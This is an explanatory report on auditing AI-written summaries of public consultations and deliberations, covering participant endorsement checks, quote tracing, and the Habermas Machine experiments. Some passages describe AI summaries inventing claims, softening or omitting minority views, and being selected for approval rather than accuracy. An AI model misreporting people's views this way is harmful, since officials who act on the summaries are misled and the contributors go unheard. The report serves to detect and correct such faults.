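# Checking AI summaries of group views: participant endorsement and quote tracing

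## What an AI summary of a group's views can get wrong

A group summary is an AI model's account of what a set of people think about a question. The contributors are the people whose words go into the model, and a source statement is one contributor's original words, written or spoken. Officials and researchers use group summaries when there are more statements than anyone has time to read. People who act on a summary usually don't see the source statements, so someone has to check whether it accurately reflects what the contributors think. Two common ways to do this are to ask the contributors whether the summary represents them and to link each claim in the summary to the source statements it is based on.

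### Where these summaries appear

Public consultations produce the most text. The UK government alone runs around 500 a year, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived page about its own AI tool. For local consultations, planners in Greater Cambridge and the University of Liverpool built PlanAI, which summarises comments on planning proposals. In a first trial, it cut analysis time from around 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes, according to the UK housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). France's national consultation of 2019, the Grand Débat, drew 1.9 million online submissions. Analysts grouped them with an AI tool, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a survey of 50 cases from 22 countries.

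In October 2025, Canada asked the public for its views on AI policy and received more than 11,300 responses, according to *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, by the country's innovation ministry, ISED. The ministry used large language models (AI that reads and writes text) to clean the answers and sort them into themes. It also published the raw data, which Scassa notes with approval in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. Outsiders could therefore compare the official summary with what people had written.

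Citizens' assemblies, in which residents meet to deliberate and make recommendations, involve fewer people but a lot of discussion. Facilitators of a Belgian citizens' panel on AI in 2023 recorded the discussions and used software to transcribe them, which saved much of the time needed for transcribing and summarising. But some practitioners quoted by DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on such assemblies, complain of a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own output when a model's summary is presented to the group as "what you said".

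Some systems go further and write a group statement, a summary that the group's members are supposed to be able to endorse jointly. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known of these systems, the Habermas Machine.

### Why nobody checks by reading everything

The UK government's tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can hardly have read them all, although the team did go through the stakeholders' responses by hand. Reading every response at two minutes each would take one person about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

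A full reading would not settle every dispute either. Two groups of experienced human reviewers agreed with each other on only 55% of the water responses, while Consult agreed with at least one of the groups on almost 83%. Comparing those percentages favors Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. The F1 score, a common measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, gives a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. Still, this test covered only sorting responses into categories, and a model that writes sentences about what people think can go wrong in many more ways.

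The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* warns of "automation bias", in which officials treat an AI system as neutral and accept its mistakes without looking further. In *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), a government project listed in the OECD's database of AI policy, staff still read and checked every response.

### A street closure in five claims

An invented case, small enough for the right answer to be known, makes the trouble easier to see. A council asks residents whether to close a street to cars, and 200 of them comment. Of these, 120 support the closure and another 30 support it only if deliveries continue. The remaining 50 oppose it: 38 because of access for disabled people, and 12 because of lost trade. An AI model condenses the 200 comments into a summary with five claims, a claim being the smallest part of a summary that can be right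 or wrong on its own:

1. Most residents support the closure.
2. Supporters want cleaner air and safer crossings.
3. Some would support it only if deliveries continue.
4. Opponents mainly fear lost trade.
5. Residents want free buses in return.

The first three claims are right, at least for the residents who commented. Claim 4 gives lost trade the wrong weight, since it worried 12 of the 50 opponents, about one in four. Claim 5 is invented, since nobody asked for free buses. The summary also leaves out access for disabled people, which 38 residents raised, though it gives a separate claim to the condition about deliveries, which only 30 raised.

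A councillor who had only the summary would have no reason to doubt it, because residents might plausibly ask for free buses and traders often oppose such schemes.

### Six faults

The street summary contains three kinds of fault. Small changes to its wording would produce three more.

| Fault | What has gone wrong | In the street example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | No contributor said it | Claim 5, on free buses |
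| Changed meaning | Contributors spoke on the point but hold a different view | Would arise if claim 3 lost its condition and read "Some support it because deliveries can continue" |
| Omitted view | A view that contributors expressed appears nowhere | Access for disabled people |
| Wrong count or weight | The view is real, but the number or the emphasis is off | Claim 4, on lost trade |
| False agreement | The text reports a consensus where people disagreed | Would arise if claim 1 read "Residents agree that the street should close" |
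| Slanted tone | The wording favours one side, even where the facts hold | Would arise if supporters "explained" and opponents "complained" |

All of these have counterparts outside the example, though the evidence is better for some than for others. The most detailed evidence comes from Canada. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the public's submissions on two topics, education and trust in AI, with the six-sentence official summary of each. Because a language model did much of the labelling and the summaries contain only twelve sentences in total, the cases below are better read as illustrations than as error rates.

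According to one sentence in the education summary, respondents emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training. The respondents whose submissions came closest to that sentence wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training focused on AI. Mahajan classes this as a reversal of meaning. It looks more like a strong demand turned into a mild preference, but the people who made the demand could reasonably object either way. Another sentence, about public infrastructure ensuring equitable access, had no close match in the submissions, and Mahajan treats it as an editorial addition. Most invented claims are probably like this one, a reasonable inference that somebody might well have made, presented where readers expect a report of what people said.

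The summaries also softened some of what people said. Mahajan matched 20 concepts between the submissions and the education summary, and the summary worded five of them more softly. Across both topics, the softening mainly affected language about urgency, opposition and risk.

The audit's evidence on omitted views is broader, because it scored each of 5,253 submissions by how close it was in meaning to the nearest summary sentence. The first version of the paper reported that the official summaries did worse on this score than a random draw of submissions. The revised abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, instead reports that the summaries score higher on average than random text of the same length, although whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the model that does the scoring. The low scores still came above all from people who criticised educational technology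 or distrusted technology and its oversight.

The loss of minority views does not seem limited to Canada. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that the models systematically under-represented minority positions. A small model trained on human ratings scored the summaries, but its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with those ratings, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

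A summary can partly omit a concern by describing it too generally. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. The summary folds these into "community impact", so readers can't tell what the 200 comments said. General wording often produces false agreement too. In another of Weinberg's imagined cases, people are split over whether to put rural clinics or urban hospitals first, but the summary hides the dispute by reporting broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure", which fits both positions.

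Weight is the hardest of the six to judge from the outside. Canada's report stated that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, and BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* objected that it was unclear who held this belief, or how many people did. The statement may be accurate, but "strongly emphasized" gives no number that a reader could check. The same is true of "most", "some" and "mainly" in the street summary until someone counts.

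One fault can also contribute to another. Claim 4 gives lost trade too much weight partly because the model dropped the objection that should have outweighed it. Deleting claim 4 would remove one fault but still leave the 38 residents out of the summary.

### The two checks

An endorsement check asks contributors to rate whether a summary represents them. The endorsement rate is the share of those asked who say it does. Each contributor is the best authority on what he or she meant, so the check draws on knowledge no outsider has. But a resident who commented on the street knows only one comment out of 200. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, also raises the rate somewhat. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people each wrote down an opinion and then judged how well a summary captured it, but the summariser had never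 seen their words. This is a useful test of whether a summary represents people with similar views, but it isn't an endorsement check. Dembrane, a tool described in Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), comes closer. Participants record their small-group conversations on their phones, the software analyses them while everyone is still in the room, and participants can challenge and refine the analysis on the spot.

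Quote tracing links each claim to the source statements that support it, usually with verbatim quotes. A statement supports a claim only if it bears the claim out when read in context. Backward tracing means starting from a claim, such as the one about free buses, and looking for the source statements behind it. Forward tracing means starting from a source statement, such as a comment about wheelchair access, and looking for a claim that reports it. As Mahajan points out, a summary can leave out many participants even if every claim traces back to at least one of them. Forward tracing is therefore the way to measure coverage, the share of contributors whose main point appears in the summary.

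*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) applies the linking to 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation on consumer protection online. Its system labels the topics that each submission raises but doesn't write a summary. It must support every label with at least one quote copied exactly from the text. The system produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 quotes, and 99.1% of the quotes matched when the researchers searched for them in the original paragraphs. Almost all the quotes are therefore real, but a text search can't determine whether each one supports its label.

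Both ideas have begun to appear in advice to governments. Beth Simone Noveck's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026) lists "traceability back to the underlying evidence" and "contestability by those being represented" among the standards for AI-assisted listening. Weinberg recommends more concretely that organisers show participants how the system categorised their input, give them a way to seek redress if it misrepresented them, and return AI-written syntheses to them for correction before any decision-maker receives them. Weinberg adds that no established international standard or certification yet exists for AI tools in public deliberation. For now, each organiser largely decides what counts as having checked a summary.

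## How the Habermas Machine experiments had participants rate group statements

The Habermas Machine has become the standard example of AI improving a group discussion, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on LessWrong. Its designers at Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who wrote about how people reach understanding by talking, and tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported that participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. Later projects build on that result. *Habermolt* (2026), for example, takes it as settled that AI can do the mediator's work, and proposes AI representatives to spare participants the reading and writing as well.

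In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants rated group statements based on their own opinions, so anyone planning an endorsement check will probably borrow from these experiments. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* that earlier research on summarising opinions had relied on third parties. They describe a forerunner of the Habermas Machine that worked in much the same way.

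### From private opinion to final choice

The groups had up to five members, who never spoke to one another. Each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up to the Science paper, describe the procedure, which ran like this:

1. Each participant rated a bare position, such as "Voting should be compulsory", and privately wrote an opinion of a few sentences.
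2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote a batch of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, called the reward model, took one participant's opinion and one candidate at a time and predicted how much that participant would agree. The predictions gave every participant a predicted ranking of the candidates.
4. The software held a simulated election, with the predicted rankings as votes.
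5. Participants rated and ranked the statements that did best. Their real rankings decided the winner.
6. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the winner. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised candidates, which went through the same selection and another round of ranking.
7. Participants chose between the first winner and the revised winner, and rated the bare position again.

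The simulated election chooses the winning statement using the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. Suppose five residents are considering a street closure, and the reward model predicts that two of them would rank full closure first, closure with deliveries second and an open street last. Two others would have the reverse order, and the fifth would prefer closure with deliveries, followed by full closure. Closure with deliveries wins because it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, although it is the first choice of only one resident. Adding near-copies of a statement doesn't change the outcome under this rule, which matters when a model writes dozens of candidates that may differ by only a few words.

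Participants first vote when they rank the candidate statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers their preferences beforehand and that they rank only the top four statements. They can reject a bad statement among those four, but they never see a good one that the reward model wrongly ranked low.

### What the rating question measured

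Participants rated the quality of each statement and answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" Neither rating measured whether the statement accurately reported what the group's members wrote. In the 2022 study, the instructions defined a high-quality statement as one that is clear and coherent and justifies its position, so a well-argued statement could still score well if it misreported what everyone wrote.

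It is reasonable to ask participants whether they agree with a group statement, since it is supposed to be something they can sign. But a person can agree with a sentence that nobody in the group said, or disagree with an accurate report of what the others think. A resident who opposes the street closure should answer "no" to "Most of us want the street closed" if asked whether they agree with the closure, but "yes" if asked whether the sentence is true.

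An example from Bakker and colleagues shows the gap. They picked it at random from the statements their model had written from three opinions on a divisive question, here whether to lower road speed limits. The statement makes three main points, and the opinions are short enough to compare with it by hand.

| Point in the group statement | What the three people had written |
|---|---|
| Current speed limits are appropriate | One person thought them mainly fine. Another wanted lower limits, and the third wanted some of the lower limits reduced, such as 30 mph in built-up areas |
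| Enforcement should be stricter, especially in places such as near schools | One person asked for better enforcement in built-up areas. Another approved of the reduced limits near schools but did not mention enforcement |
| People need more education about driving too fast, including its effects on fuel use and pollution | Nobody asked for education. One person gave fuel use and pollution as reasons to lower the limits |

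Two of the three people wanted at least some limits lowered, but the statement says that the limits are fine. As a summary, it contains an invented claim and changes the participants' meaning, though it isn't bad as a proposal that three people might accept. One example can't give an error rate, and this one comes from the older system, but it shows the kinds of errors that an agreement rating can miss.

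The Habermas Machine could write a statement containing an idea that no participant had suggested. This happened in a session on compulsory voting that *Habermas Machine* retells from the paper's supplementary materials, where the statement proposed that the government should invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. The group ranked it first anyway, perhaps rightly, since a good mediator often proposes something new. But a reader who took the statement for a report of what the participants had said would be wrong about where the idea came from. Quote tracing would have exposed this, but the experiments didn't include it.

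Agreement ratings contain some information about whether the model was given a person's opinion. Bakker and colleagues tested this by silently leaving out one or two of a group's five opinions before the model wrote its statement, then having everyone in the group rate it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the people left out rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This is probably the best evidence from this line of work that endorsement responds to content. The effect is still small. It shows up in an average over many ratings, but one person's score is not enough to tell whether the model was given that person's opinion.

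The ratings were also noisy. Bakker and colleagues showed each statement twice, in a new order the second time, and excluded participants whose two sets of ratings didn't match well enough. In the evaluations this removed 523 of 1,687 people, about three in ten, although the study paid £15 an hour on average. An organiser who asks only once can't identify these people. Asking twice still doesn't catch every unreliable rater, because someone who agrees with every statement gives matching ratings both times.

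### The comparison with human mediators

In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues had both the machine and a human mediator write statements for 75 groups. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The statements differed in length, which can influence readers, but the preference remained when the researchers controlled for it. *Habermas Machine* points out that the mediators had no training and came from the same pool of people as the participants, so this modest lead was not over strong competition. The mediators also needed several minutes for what the machine did in seconds, and the researchers put more weight on speed and scale than on outperforming people.

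Participants rated the machine's statements as more informative, clear and unbiased. External judges, who hadn't taken part in the groups, also rated them higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and perceived fairness. But perceived fairness is an overall impression, and a statement can seem fair even if it includes a point that nobody raised, as the one about speed limits did.

Revision had a larger effect than the choice of mediator. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner in 64 to 68% of cases. The researchers ran an extra cohort and ruled out effort justification, the tendency to value something more after working on it, which could have applied because participants had just written critiques. The most likely remaining explanation is that the critiques contained information the machine had missed or got wrong. An organiser who collects only a score from contributors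 doesn't get that information.

The final ratings are harder to interpret because people's opinions moved during the procedure. Groups were less divided afterwards, while participants who only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, didn't converge. In 66.6% of rounds, participants said that the final group opinion best expressed their current view. Somebody who wrote against the closure but was won over by a statement that allowed deliveries would honestly say that the statement expressed their view, even though it differed from their original comment. That rating may record a view that the statement helped to form.

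### How much weight the minority got

Participants' ratings can't show whether the machine favoured the larger side, so Tessler and colleagues measured this separately with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers compared the embeddings of opposite positions, such as "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory", to find the direction in which "for" differs from "against". They could then place every opinion and group statement along that direction.

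In simplified form, the weight of the minority is the number *w* that makes this equation fit:

position of the statement = *w* × average position of the minority + (1 − *w*) × average position of the majority

The researchers found that the first statements gave the minority a weight of 0.29, and the statements revised after the critiques gave it 0.36. If the majority sits at +1 and the minority at −1, these weights put the statements at +0.42 and +0.28. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, so the first statements gave them almost exactly their share and the revised ones gave them more. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports the suggested explanation that a first statement weighing all opinions equally draws criticism from people in the minority, and the revision then responds to them.

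The test is decent evidence that the machine did not, on average, drown out the minority. It is much weaker evidence about any single statement, because an average of 0.29 could include some statements that ignore the minority and others that give it far too much weight. The measure also places statements on a single scale from "for" to "against", so it can't distinguish between different reasons for the same position. In the street example, a statement that attributed all the opposition to lost trade could get the same score as one that also mentioned access for disabled people.

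*Habermas Machine* calls this kind of analysis "pretty ad hoc", which seems fair. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also call the measure imperfect, because common ground often consists of new framings that don't lie between the original opinions.

### Endorsement as a training target

DeepMind trained the reward model on participants' rankings, and the system uses that model in a simulated election to pick the statements that people are most likely to endorse. The main result of the experiments is that people did endorse them, which is good evidence that the training worked but isn't an independent test of the statements. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high ratings. The machine differed from an ordinary language model more in how it selected statements for approval than in how it wrote them.

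Which statement has the most approval depends on how the system combines people's scores. The 2022 version could maximise either the group's average predicted agreement or the predicted agreement of its least satisfied member. If a statement has predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, its average is 6 and its minimum is 2. A blander statement with five 5s has an average and minimum of 5, so only the second rule would choose it. In practice, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two rules. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because participants could gain influence over an average score by exaggerating their likes and dislikes. Both systems select statements for approval, so accuracy matters only as far as participants reward it.

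The researchers were aware of one version of the problem, in which the model learns to write pleasant statements that any group would like. They addressed it with the test that omitted opinions. Leaving out a person's opinion lowered that person's agreement, which wouldn't have happened if the statements were merely pleasant. The model also kept its lead over the other models with new participants and on topics that weren't in its training data. These results are good evidence that the statements weren't generic, but they don't show that the statements were accurate, since a model can use a person's opinion to predict what that person will accept without reporting the opinion correctly. Bakker and colleagues concede that they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements, which may simply have been better written.

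Participants may also endorse a statement because they approve of the process. They have had a say, an apparently neutral party has listened, and agreeing with the result seems fair. They also knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, which may have added to this effect. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised the point in a letter to Science in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood how it works, including its ranking method, and that researchers should study how this affects the outcome. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, adds that people who take a machine to be neutral may examine its text less critically.

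Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply partly with the extra cohort, which dealt with one way that taking part might raise approval. The participants whose opinions were omitted also show that process can't be the whole explanation, because as far as they knew they had gone through the same process as everyone else, and they still agreed less. Process could still raise everybody's rating by a similar amount, which wouldn't show up in a comparison between two statements from the same procedure. This makes the preferences between statements more trustworthy than the overall level of endorsement, which is the figure an organiser would most like to quote. The authors also mention that the bias could run the other way, because some people distrust a result when they learn that an algorithm produced it.

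### Critics of the aim itself

Some critics object to the goal more than to the measurements. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design leaves no room for a discussion to end without an agreement, or with the discovery that the two sides can't be reconciled. On this reading, the design misapplies Habermas, who wants people to be open to agreement when they argue but doesn't require a discussion to produce it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, likewise questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whose moral views it includes. Sætra objects that the study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another, so the machine may have only found acceptable wording and created an "illusion of consensus".

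The authors accept part of this. Tessler and colleagues write that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation, and the 2022 paper warns that somebody could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it isn't. Participants could also give a statement a low rating. One of the five participants in the session on compulsory voting still disagreed with the majority at the end. But a ranking always puts one statement first, even if everybody dislikes all four, and readers can't tell from a text that begins "We believe" how many people support it.

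How much the objection matters depends on the use. If a council wants a proposal that residents can accept, optimising for agreement is sensible, and the council can debate the proposal afterwards. It is a problem if the council wants to know what residents think, because they may be split, and selecting for approval favours statements that smooth over the disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several of these critiques and concludes that endorsement isn't enough by itself and participants also need to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them.

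### From five people to a thousand

With five opinions, a participant who doubts a statement could in principle check it by reading the other four. The 2022 system couldn't handle many more than five, because its model accepted only short inputs. That limit has largely gone, and the difficulty now is for people to check the statements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions relies on opinions the model made up. They also think that optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland and uninformative statements. The 2024 statements were informative, but the researchers don't assume the same would be true of larger and more varied groups.

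They suggest letting participants see and correct what the reward model predicts about them, or having a second AI system criticise the statement to help people find its flaws. They consider hierarchical aggregation the most promising proposal because it splits the job into pieces small enough to check. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write one statement per table, combine these in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. This takes 111 statements instead of one, but each draws on only ten shorter texts, and participants can inspect every level.

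An endorsement check would work well at the tables, where each person can compare the statement with nine other opinions. It would work less well at higher levels, where people would be judging combinations of statements from tables they never sat at. Seating could also matter. If 100 of the 1,000 residents are worried about wheelchair access and sit one to a table, every table might drop the point as one person's concern, and the clusters would never receive it. If those 100 people filled ten tables, it would be the main point at all ten. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say the method still needs testing in real settings, and a test would have to vary who sits with whom.

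## Writing the endorsement question and choosing who answers it

In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said whether they personally agreed with a statement, which makes sense for a text they might sign. A council that wants an accurate report of what residents wrote needs a different question. Asking whether the summary "represents" them doesn't solve the problem, because that word covers at least four questions:

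1. Do you agree with this text?
2. Does it report your view correctly?
3. Does it report the group fairly?
4. Is anything important to you missing?

Suppose one of the 200 residents in the street example is a shopkeeper. He wrote that the closure would drive away customers and that, if it went ahead, he would need a loading bay round the corner. He now reads the five-claim summary.

| Question | His answer | Reason |
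|---|---|---|
| Do you agree? | No | He opposes the closure and doesn't want to pay for free buses |
| Is your view correct? | Yes | Claim 4 says that opponents fear lost trade |
| Is the group reported fairly? | Can't tell | He has read only his own comment, so he doesn't know that most opponents were worried about access |
| Is anything missing? | Yes | The loading bay |

If the council asks only whether the summary represents him, he can honestly say yes or no, and nobody will know which of the four questions he answered. The summary leaves out the view of a wheelchair user who objected because of access, but it doesn't misreport her view. The question about people's own views therefore needs a third option besides "yes" and "no", such as "my view isn't in the summary".

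Asking people about their own views also doesn't establish whether a summary represents the group accurately. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one person who holds the opposite. A text that gives the two opinions equal space can report all ten people's views correctly and still mislead readers about the balance. Contributors can rarely judge that balance. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), the company's AI model Claude interviewed 80,508 people and sorted them by what they most wanted from AI. It put 18.8% under "professional excellence". Those people could say whether the label fit their own views, but not whether the percentage was right.

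For a report of what people think, the endorsement rate should come from the question about their own views. The question about omissions should come immediately after it. The question about the group is only worth asking people who have seen a good part of what the others wrote.

Qualitative researchers have long sent findings back to the people they interviewed, a practice called member checking. *The dual meaning of trustworthiness* notes that it has become common, although its tangible benefits "remain unclear". Human researchers wrote most of the findings in these studies, so the studies are more useful as a guide to wording the endorsement question than as evidence about AI summaries. Some of the studies combine two questions in one. For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), a study of software developers, researchers asked interviewees about their level of agreement with "and/or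 the relevance of" the findings. A developer who finds a claim relevant but wrong has no clear answer. The email to interviewees in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) is a better model. It has separate questions about how accurately the findings captured the person's thoughts, what to add or emphasise, and what to remove or revise.

### Wordings and rates in AI projects

AI projects have asked people to rate quite different things. Anthropic (2025) tested its interviewing tool by having an AI model interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people in the US helped divide budgets for AI safety. For one budget, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then argued for their views in a discussion with other agents.

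An older project came closer to having people rate a summary. In August 2024, for a revised version of *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish and colleagues had 100 US residents write about abortion. Their system, built on the now outdated model GPT-4o, produced five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the population. Another 100 people then rated the statements.

| Study | What people rated | Wording | Result |
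|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their own interview | "How well did this conversation capture your thoughts", from 1 to 7 | 96.96% chose 5 or higher |
| Anthis and colleagues | Their AI agent | "Did your AI agent represent your opinions accurately?", plus a question on whether the agent had said anything the participant wouldn't say, both from 1 to 10 | Participants "generally agreed" that the agent was accurate and added nothing they wouldn't have said |
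| *Generative Social Choice* | A statement based on other people's answers | "how well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?", on seven labelled levels | 84 of 100 chose one of the top two levels for the statement matched to them |

The 97% is the easiest of these results to misread, because participants were rating a conversation in which they had just given their views. The report that Anthropic wrote from all 1,250 interviews could still have left those views out. Anthropic also warns that participants knew an AI system was interviewing them about AI, which may have affected their answers.

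The two questions in the study by Anthis and colleagues are worth copying because an agent can report someone's opinions accurately and still add opinions of its own. The study also gives a good reason not to replace them with a question about satisfaction. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6 on average and having an agent speak for them 6.9. Their view of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of this gap. One participant complained that the agent "was steamrolled", which can happen even when an agent represents someone accurately.

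The 84 out of 100 depends heavily on the matching. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in whichever way gave the highest average rating. Across all the statements in the survey, including five that GPT-4o had written in a single step for comparison, the median rating was only "moderately". The five comparison statements did nearly as well after the same matching, with 78 people in the top two levels. Because the raters hadn't contributed, the result shows how well the statements fit the wider public. In the 2025 follow-up, Boehmer and colleagues tested a newer system on existing drug reviews and an online discussion, using a language model to estimate how people would rate the statements. Comparing systems this way takes little effort, but it gives no endorsement rate, since nobody asked the people themselves.

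### Whole summary or claim by claim

A single rating of the whole summary takes little time and gives one number to report, but it doesn't show where the fault is. Residents could instead compare each claim in the street summary with their own comment and choose between "I said this", "I said something different" and "I didn't mention it". Claim 5 would stand out because nobody would say they had asked for free buses, whereas few people would mark down the whole summary for it. This format still needs the question about omissions, because residents can't rate a claim about access for disabled people if the summary doesn't include one.

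Going through findings one at a time seems to produce useful objections. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) presented its preliminary findings to four of its five interviewees, who confirmed some claims and qualified or contradicted others. Several examples in the final paper came from that session. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve people read a 15-page report before individual interviews in which researchers asked about each finding, including whether it was inaccurate or overstated, though participants generally found the report consistent with their experience. In *Clinician perspectives on the process of change in an adolescent eating disorder Day Program*, by contrast, all twelve participants received a short summary, and the ten who replied suggested no changes. The medium may also matter, since people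 probably say more in a conversation than in an email.

Rating many claims is tiring, so an organiser can divide a long summary among the contributors. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) had each paid participant rate compromises for only five pairs of opinions, because people in a pilot felt that more would be tiring and less reliable. If a summary has 40 claims and each of 200 contributors rates five of them at random, every claim gets about 25 ratings. That is enough for claims about common views but may be too few for a rare one. About one time in five, 25 random residents would include none of the 12 who worried about lost trade. If the organiser then deleted that claim as invented, the summary would lose a real view.

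### A scale, yes or no, or two texts

A yes-or-no question gives the endorsement rate directly, and anyone can understand the result. But a resident who thinks the summary gets their view mostly right still has to choose yes or no. A scale avoids this, though somebody then has to decide which points count as endorsement. In the abortion pilot, 54 people chose the highest level for their matched statement, 84 chose one of the top two, and 99 chose "well" or better. An organiser could report any of these numbers as the endorsement rate, so they should choose the cut-off before seeing the answers and publish the full distribution of answers.

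Fish and colleagues used a lopsided scale, with two levels below "moderately" and four above it, so that people who broadly liked a statement could still say how closely it fitted their views. This helps if most answers will be favourable. But people may infer from the scale that the organiser expects a favourable answer, so a balanced scale is safer when the overall level of endorsement matters.

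Another option is to show people two texts and ask which one represents them better. This reduces the influence of people who rate everything highly, but it takes more reading, and the better text may still be bad. Asking people to rate both texts gives more information. Anthis and colleagues did this in a separate experiment with simulated people, whose AI agents discussed rules for groups of AI agents. The simulated people rated how far the resulting policy represented their perspective on a scale from 1 to 5. Their own group's policy averaged 4.65, but this is less impressive given that a policy from another group averaged 3.97. Real people may answer differently, but their ratings also need this kind of comparison. A deliberately wrong decoy summary would provide an even clearer comparison.

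### What contributors should see before they answer

People should say whether a summary reports their own view before they read what others wrote, because opinions can change during the process, as they did in the Habermas Machine experiments. In the study with 746 people, participants' budgets shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points when they joined the discussion themselves.

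The question about the group has to come later, because people need something to judge it by. *Seeking support or avoiding it?* (2025), a study of university students in Honduras, asked the two questions at different stages. Students first confirmed a summary of their own interview. Later, four randomly chosen students commented on the combined findings, which they saw alongside interview excerpts. One remarked on how consistent the barriers to seeking help were across the interviews, which nobody could judge from a single interview. However, the researchers chose the excerpts. A council could instead show residents a random selection of comments, so that the author of the summary doesn't also choose the evidence for it.

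Showing contributors their own source statement beside the summary mainly helps them remember what they said. *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) describes returning data or results to participants to check them for accuracy. In the researchers' own version, participants did this several months after the interview. After that long, few people will remember exactly what they wrote in a consultation. Memory was a more serious problem in *Because my brain isn’t as active as it should be*, a study of people with posterior cortical atrophy, a progressive brain condition that affects vision. The researchers worried that participants might misremember their accounts or have changed their views, so they presented the findings to two support groups instead.

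Showing participants their original comments lets most of them compare the summary directly with what they said. Some will object to any paraphrase, and the organiser has to keep a link between each person and their comment, which an anonymous consultation may not allow. Where it is possible, showing the comments is usually worthwhile, because otherwise people compare the summary with what they think now.

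### A box for corrections

A rating doesn't tell an organiser what to fix. In *How young people perceive change to occur in family therapy for anorexia nervosa*, three young people replied to the member check, and all three said the findings fitted their experience well. One still asked for more emphasis on education about weight gain. A form with only a rating scale would have missed this request.

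Specific prompts probably work better than an empty box labelled "comments". Fish and colleagues asked people to explain their ratings by naming parts of the statement they agreed or disagreed with, and anything the researchers could add or make more concrete. *Habermolt* proposes letting people who correct their AI representative choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". The same choice would be useful here, because a change of mind doesn't make a summary of the original comments wrong.

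Still, many people won't volunteer corrections, so an organiser can't treat an empty box as approval. On the Habermolt platform, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions for them ever revised one, although the platform sends weekly emails inviting them to review what their agent did.

The question about omissions is easier to answer if people have something definite to look for. In the experiment with simulated people, each of them named the one rule they most wanted before the discussion and later looked for it in the final policy. They found it in 90% of cases, compared with 69% when the policy came from another group. The 69% is high partly because some wishes were common. For example, 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kinds of action. A council could ask residents for their most important point when they comment, then show each resident their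 own point beside the summary.

### Who should answer

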